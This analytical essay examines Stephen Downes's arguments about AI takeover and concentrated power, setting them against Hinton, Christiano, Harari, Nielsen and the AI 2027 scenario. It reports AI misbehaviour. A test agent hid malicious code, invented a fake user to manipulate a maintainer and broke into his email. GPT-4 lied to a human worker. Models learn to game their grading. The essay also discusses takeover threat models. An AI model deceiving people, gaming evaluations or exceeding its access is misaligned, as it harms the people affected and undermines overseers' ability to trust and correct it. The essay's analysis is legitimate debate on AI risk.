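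The word "either" slightly misstates Hinton's and Marcus's positions. Hinton had declined to predict a takeover and Marcus had declined to rule one out, whereas Downes predicted that it would not happen. He did not call it impossible, and he gave no probability. The remark about science fiction doesn't help estimate one, since a long history in fiction shows mainly that the idea isn't new.

His "bad actors" are also a wider group than Marcus's. Marcus meant people who misuse AI deliberately, while Downes's description includes the careless and badly informed. Earlier, when Marcus raised cybercrime and fake news, Downes replied that people already do both on a massive scale and that the real danger was AI making them available to everyone, not just large corporations and nation states. In this post, at least, he feared that the power to do harm would spread, though in his writing he more often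 worries that too few people will hold it.

The pieces of his position fit together like this:

1. Neural networks reason along much the same lines as people.
2. They have advantages of speed and scale.
3. So they will eventually surpass people.
4. Machines that surpass people will remain under human control, or will never try to escape it.
5. So AI will not take over.

Downes asserts the first three steps and the last. He never states the fourth, and without it the fifth does not follow.

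Marcus didn't need the fourth step, because he rejected the first three. He thought machines were nowhere near human intelligence, so he could reasonably rank human criminals as the greatest danger. Downes adopted Marcus's ranking but rejected the view of AI that supported it. Because he agreed with Hinton about what these systems are, he needed his own reason to fear them less.

The post offers some material for one. Its claim that machines have no authority "just yet" describes 2023 and doesn't address a machine that has surpassed us. Its claim that people will educate AI is more promising, but the first premise complicates it. If machines learn from people and reason as people do, they may also pick up ambition and deceit, and Downes's own chief worry is how people behave. He doesn't fall back on regulation either, since he said in the interview with Panke that it might at best prevent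 the AI we don't want, and might not even do that.

A defender of Downes could say that being intelligent is different from wanting power, since a chess program can beat everyone without wanting to control them. That is true, and Downes may have this in mind when he lists the machines that already outdo us. Hinton also separates intelligence from goals, but he draws the opposite lesson. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as saying that "the central difficulty" is that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring goodwill either, and people may still be in the way of a system pursuing some other goal. The distinction therefore removes one reason to expect a takeover but doesn't supply the missing step in Downes's argument. His later expectation that many AIs will compete with one another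 is a better candidate for that step, though such competition need not leave people in charge of them.

### The exchange three years later

Hinton has become more worried. At a series of public lectures he hosted in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, advertised in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, he told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared human oversight of it to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said he could think of few cases in nature where a less intelligent system controls a more intelligent one.

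His guest lecturer was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped create the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, whether or not they hate people. By his definition, anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

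Hinton's own estimate is less clear. In the headline of Alpañés's (2026) interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, he denies being a "doomer" and gives a 1% chance that AI will destroy us. A month later, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and Hinton saw "a significant chance of that". A 1% chance of extinction might count as significant, but his reasons are a safer guide to his view than either answer. He told Kennedy that people could still do a lot to prevent extinction but were not making nearly enough effort. He wanted to slow development, and Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China gets there first did not convince him.

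Hinton had also changed his mind about his life's work. In 2023 he told CBS News he had no regrets, because of the good AI could do. Now he thought humanity might have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). He expected that AI might cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. An incident of that size would be a fair test of Downes's hope that people can adapt.

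Hinton has moved closer to Downes on the remedy. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports his view that people must teach AI to care about them. Both men think much depends on how people teach these systems. Downes writes as though teachers broadly know how to do this, but Hinton thinks present training may teach the wrong lesson, because a system that gives answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended.

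Downes's remark about authority has held up worst. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code used to build its successors, and companies let agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, run programs and use the internet. Field reports that AI systems are also learning to game the way people grade them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage AI as schools manage pupils, by testing it repeatedly.

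Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. As Field relates it, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public site, hid what it had done, and invented a second user to persuade the site's maintainer that its request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Hinton had told Pelley that machines would learn to manipulate people who stood in their way, and this agent tried to manipulate one maintainer to complete one task. The agent was not trying to take over anything, and the incident does not show that AI seeks power for its own sake.

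This case still fits Downes's ranking of the dangers poorly, because nobody running the test had set out to use AI against the maintainer. The testers might count as bad actors in his broad sense, which includes fallible people who make mistakes. But then almost any accident with AI would be the work of bad actors, and so would a takeover that began with an accident.

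## Superhuman AI, concentrated power and safety rules

In 2025 Downes linked to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published that April with several colleagues. Downes quoted its opening prediction that superhuman AI would affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. OEG Connect, a forum for people in open education, also reproduced the prediction and linked to the scenario.

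One of Kokotajlo's co-authors summarised the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and in the arms race both countries cut corners on safety. If the AI is misaligned, it could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If it is aligned, power by default goes to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch, an arrangement the co-author calls "technofeudalism". The team considered this a fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase had already slipped to 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it in the early 2030s.

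Downes compared the scenario with Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted a similar upheaval in 2045. "You don't need to agree with the authors to be sobered by it," he wrote, and added that even the sceptics admit something is going on. He had not conceded as much to the pause letter or the extinction statement. He didn't say what had sobered him, though it could have been the speed, the takeover or the oligarchs.

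Downes's one complaint was that Kokotajlo and his colleagues discuss only AI models and ignore developments in other fields, such as biotechnology. That is a little unfair, since in one of the scenario's two endings the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Perhaps Downes still had Kurzweil in mind and meant that biotechnology will change people while AI changes machines. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thought that enhancing people so they could keep up with AI would probably add to the danger, because more capable minds of any kind bring destructive technologies closer.

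### Networks and equilibrium

Some years earlier Downes had recommended an article by the technologist Joi Ito against the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon far surpass ours and transform everything. Ito thought people were treating it as a "saviour or judgment day", and he preferred to study the system that humans and machines form together. Downes agreed but wanted to say "networks" instead of "systems", which suggests a direction and a built-in goal. He wrote that networks function as ecosystems and tend toward equilibrium, "if they tend toward anything at all".

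This remark does not show that the explosion in *AI 2027* will fizzle out. *AI 2027* describes a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and such a loop settles only when something holds it back. Ecosystems do reach equilibrium, but sometimes after a new species has wiped out several others. In his parenthesis, Downes also takes back most of the reassurance.

By July 2026 Downes had found a better candidate for what might slow AI's effects. He recommended a keynote whose speaker argued that superintelligence won't have large effects by itself, because the bottlenecks are in decisions, testing, evaluation and other work that has to happen outside the AI lab. Downes called the transcript "excellent" and urged readers to give it close attention, but he didn't quite say he agreed with it. Kokotajlo had met this objection many times. According to his co-author at Astral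 Codex Ten, he answered every question about bottlenecks on one podcast by saying that his model already included them and that progress would be even faster without them. The dispute is therefore about how much bottlenecks slow progress, and Downes offered no estimate. Bottlenecks would give people more time, but they don't determine who ends up in charge.

### Super-powerful, not super-intelligent

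Downes (2025) made his most direct argument about superintelligence in *What happens when intelligence outgrows its creators*, a comment on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's article of the same title, which Big Think published on 24 December 2025. The problem, Downes wrote, is that an AI could become super-powerful, "just the way we allow some people to be", not that it may become super-intelligent.

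He then quoted Harari's scenario in which the richest person in the United States is an incorporated AI that gives billions of dollars to candidates, who broaden the rights of AIs in return. In Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari*, an earlier conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, Harari explained how this could happen. American law already treats corporations as legal persons with freedom of speech. Until now this has been partly a fiction, because human executives, lawyers and accountants made all of a corporation's decisions. An incorporated AI could make them itself. It could sell its services online, invest the earnings on Wall Street and become a billionaire, and as a legal person it could spend the money on politics.

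Downes therefore concluded that if society stops people from becoming super-powerful, it can stop AIs too. "But, who dares take on a Musk?" he asked. "Or even an Irving". The Irvings are presumably the New Brunswick family who own Canada's largest oil refinery.

The argument usefully directs attention to something people could change. A rule that no one may spend a billion dollars on an election would stop Harari's AI, and nobody would need to know whether it was conscious or even very clever. Harari would instead deny AIs legal personhood. Arlene Goldbard, a writer who blogs on culture and politics, quotes him as telling Ezra Klein in May 2026 that recognising AIs as legal persons is "the moment you really lose control". Goldbard adds that several American states have introduced or passed laws against AI personhood. Downes's remedy is broader, because an AI without legal personhood could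 still work through a willing human owner, and a limit on the owner's power would still apply.

The contrast between power and intelligence is weaker. In Harari's scenario, the AI makes billions because it is so intelligent, and without that intelligence it would go bankrupt. Intelligence is one way to get power, so people who worry about superintelligence are usually already worried about power.

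Limits on each person's wealth also assume that persons can be counted. Nielsen points out that anyone who can make one such artificial mind can make a million, each running a thousand times faster. A million AIs that each stay under the limit could together exceed any human fortune. Downes expects AIs to pursue different agendas and sometimes compete, in which case their wealth might not add up to a single power. It could if the AIs were copies of one system with the same aim.

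An AI that ignores the law is a harder case. Harari's AI works for its money, invests it and makes donations, so a court could freeze its account. An AI could also break into computers, steal money or deceive people into helping it. The Claude agent in the British test did this on a small scale when it broke into a maintainer's email, and it did not need equal legal status to do so. The law would still have some hold on such an AI, but only while it depended on people for chips and electricity, because the owners of data centres can be fined or jailed. In *AI 2027* the misaligned system moves against people after it has stopped needing them.

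Nielsen considered almost the same answer as Downes's, that people will control superintelligence as they control other powerful actors, through institutions, norms, laws and education. He thought this was a better reply than "we can simply turn them off", but said it works only if governance keeps pace with what the systems can do. Downes's question about Musk suggests he doubts that governance has kept pace even with rich people.

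### Whose power?

Nielsen shares Downes's starting point. He thinks people focus too much on whether AI will go rogue, and that those who find this implausible wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. In his view, the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. But he means something different by power than Downes does. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it make and release a lethal virus. He fears that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy enough for a small group to use.

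Such a cult needn't be rich or have influence over Congress, so a limit on wealth and political spending wouldn't constrain it. Spreading capable AI more widely might give more groups like it the means to do harm. Nielsen wants to build up institutions and defences outside the few companies that hold the power, rather than leave it with them. He also worries that work on alignment makes the companies' products more attractive and so speeds up the race. Downes would probably like that programme. In early 2026 he cited the publisher Tim O'Reilly's case for decentralised systems and called centralisation by educational institutions "exactly the wrong response". But decentralising institutions is safer than decentralising the ability to make a pathogen, and Downes's argument about super-powerful persons doesn't distinguish between the two.

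In a post from the autumn of 2025, Downes quoted an argument that AI will not take over, and that the real risk is "the most sophisticated exploitation technology ever created" in the hands of those who have always dominated. He thought the argument had merit but doubted that the most sophisticated tool is the most effective. He noted that rulers in North Korea and Afghanistan had cut off the internet entirely, which was arguably a more effective way of exploiting people.

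Shutting down a network is a crude and powerful weapon, but the ruler loses the network too. In The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, Harari explained that the KGB would have needed 400 million agents to follow 200 million Soviet citizens around the clock in two shifts, and somebody would then have had to read 200 million reports a day. Phones and cameras can now track people, and AI can read the reports. If that is right, AI's sophistication matters because it removes the old limit on how closely a government can watch its people.

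AI may also remove another limit on rulers, their need for other people's work. In a 2025 post on job losses, Downes quoted the claim that democracy rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". In 2026 he relayed the writer Cory Doctorow's view that billionaires poured money into AI because they fantasise about a world without other people, who insist on having their own goals. Downes did not adopt either claim outright, but together they make the strongest case for his ranking of the dangers, because rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers have less reason to bargain with anyone.

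The same reasoning makes AI takeover harder to dismiss. Rulers who replaced their workers and soldiers with AI would depend on the AI to obey them, and if it stopped obeying, the rest of the population would have little leverage to resist it. *AI 2027* tells a story that branches into rule by oligarchs if alignment works and rule by machines if it fails. Someone who fears the oligarchs more has reason to want alignment to succeed and also to ask who will own the aligned AI.

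### Learning from people

Stefanie Panke asked Downes whether governments should regulate AI, or whether competition or the market would solve the problem. He said regulation, rules and principles may set boundaries but cannot create the AI people want. AI learns from people's words, pictures and videos, and he said it will eventually walk the streets and learn from the signs, graffiti and parks. People therefore shape AI much as they shape students, who learn by imitation rather than by being told. In his view, sets of principles for AI are attempts to force behaviour on it and won't work. Each person has a little agency over what AI becomes, he said, and it would be worse "to grant a small number of people a large amount of agency".

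Downes had expressed a similar worry when the education researcher George Veletsianos suggested that designers should guide chatbots toward particular values. As Veletsianos quotes him, Downes thought people might become uncomfortable if one designer's values outweighed the combined insights of the thousands or millions whose voices feed into an AI. This is a serious objection to leaving alignment to a few companies, because somebody has to choose the values and nobody elected the people now doing it.

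Downes's answer to Panke nonetheless conflates rules for machines with rules for their makers. A law that requires a company to let outsiders test a model before release does not require the model to learn anything. The limit on super-powerful persons would also be a rule for makers and owners. Downes can say that rules are able to set boundaries such as this limit, but then he needs those boundaries to hold, and he doubts that they will.

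The claim about learning is partly right. A language model picks up the habits of the people whose text it learns to predict. Harari often describes a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a human worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Harari concluded that it had learned to lie the way people and animals learn things, by interacting with the world. A simpler explanation, which favours Downes, is that GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of writing in which people make excuses.

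However, training does not stop there. Nielsen recalls that early chatbots were often offensive, and that training on people's ratings, a technique Christiano helped create, made ChatGPT far more polite, even though people in general had not become more polite. The ratings also come from people, so Downes is still right in a loose sense. But the raters are a small group following a company's instructions, which gives a few people the sort of influence he distrusts.

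Companies also train models on written principles. In the method Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Taken literally, "AI learns from people, not from principles" is therefore false. A defender of Downes could reply that a model can apply a principle such as honesty only because human writing has given it examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. That seems correct, so principles and examples work together. This does not show how well a model keeps to its principles when it could gain something by breaking them.

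Learning from rewards is a bigger problem for Downes, because it need not involve imitation. Harari's example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company gave its recommendation algorithms the goal of increasing engagement. Through trial and error on millions of users, the algorithms came to promote hatred and fear, which kept people on the site, and they spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority during a campaign of ethnic cleansing. Nobody at Facebook had wanted that, and the algorithms were not copying anyone's editorial judgement.

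Downes's remedy of becoming better people would have helped somewhat, because better people would have clicked on less hatred. But most of the fault was in the algorithms' goal, and Harari wants to address that by making companies liable for what their algorithms do. The same problem arises when language models learn to game their grading, however well the people in the training data behaved. Becoming better people is a good idea for other reasons, but it would not fix the grading.

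### AI in the loop

In April 2025 Downes publicised a paragraph he had written for *Being Human in 2035*, an Elon University report on how AI will change human life. He predicted that things will be smarter than people, and that society will therefore devise "AI-in-the-loop" policies to help "very fallible humans" think and create more safely. These would reverse the approach of "human-in-the-loop" policies, which require a person to check or approve what an AI system does, to stop it from "running amok".

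For many tasks this is sensible. Software that catches a doctor's oversight saves lives, and an AI that questioned a president's order to launch missiles might save a great many. But an AI in the loop protects against human error, and the reason to keep a human in the loop is different: the AI may be wrong or may pursue something its users did not intend. A hospital can have both checks. Replacing the human check with the AI check makes sense only if someone has already established that the AI is trustworthy, and an AI can be smarter than its users without being trustworthy.

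Who supplies the AI also matters. In a January essay for another Elon University study, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Downes (2026) predicted that AI providers would create artificial scarcity and charge rents. A school might require one company's service while the local telecom supported another's, and a car might not run without monthly payments to a third.

### A "former elite"

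The rest of the essay is much more cheerful. The university had asked what people must do to stay resilient as AI plays a larger part in their lives, and Downes replied that preserving skills and self-worth "won't be a problem". He wrote that humans would take to their new capabilities "like fish to water". He expected AI and robots to eliminate most white-collar and blue-collar jobs, leaving work for people who care for others, service machines, or have new experiences and share them. The main skill would be describing clearly what one wants.

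Downes attributed much of the worry to people in the knowledge industries, leadership, finance and the professions, whom he called a "former elite". He summarised their question as "what will people do without us to guide them?" He was writing about the survey's questions on resilience, not about extinction, so he was not explaining Hinton's fears. The argument resembles his response to the pause letter, in which he looked for the sponsors' motives.

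As with the letter, the motives of people who worry about AI do not settle whether they are right. Nielsen calls it "too glib" to explain the dispute over existential risk by self-interest. He notes that many of the worried have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and that the sceptics have a far greater interest in staying alive than in getting rich.

The essay is also hard to reconcile with Downes's fear of concentrated power. He assumes that when managers and professionals lose their advantages, ordinary people will manage themselves, and he says that being led will then look like "an abdication of responsibility". But the power could just as easily pass to the companies that own the AI, which he predicts will be able to stop people's cars. He expects most AI to disappear into other products, where people will object to it no more than they now object to child labour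 in making their electronics. That would make the owners harder to challenge. The essay does not include the limit on super-powerful persons that he had proposed in his comment on Harari.
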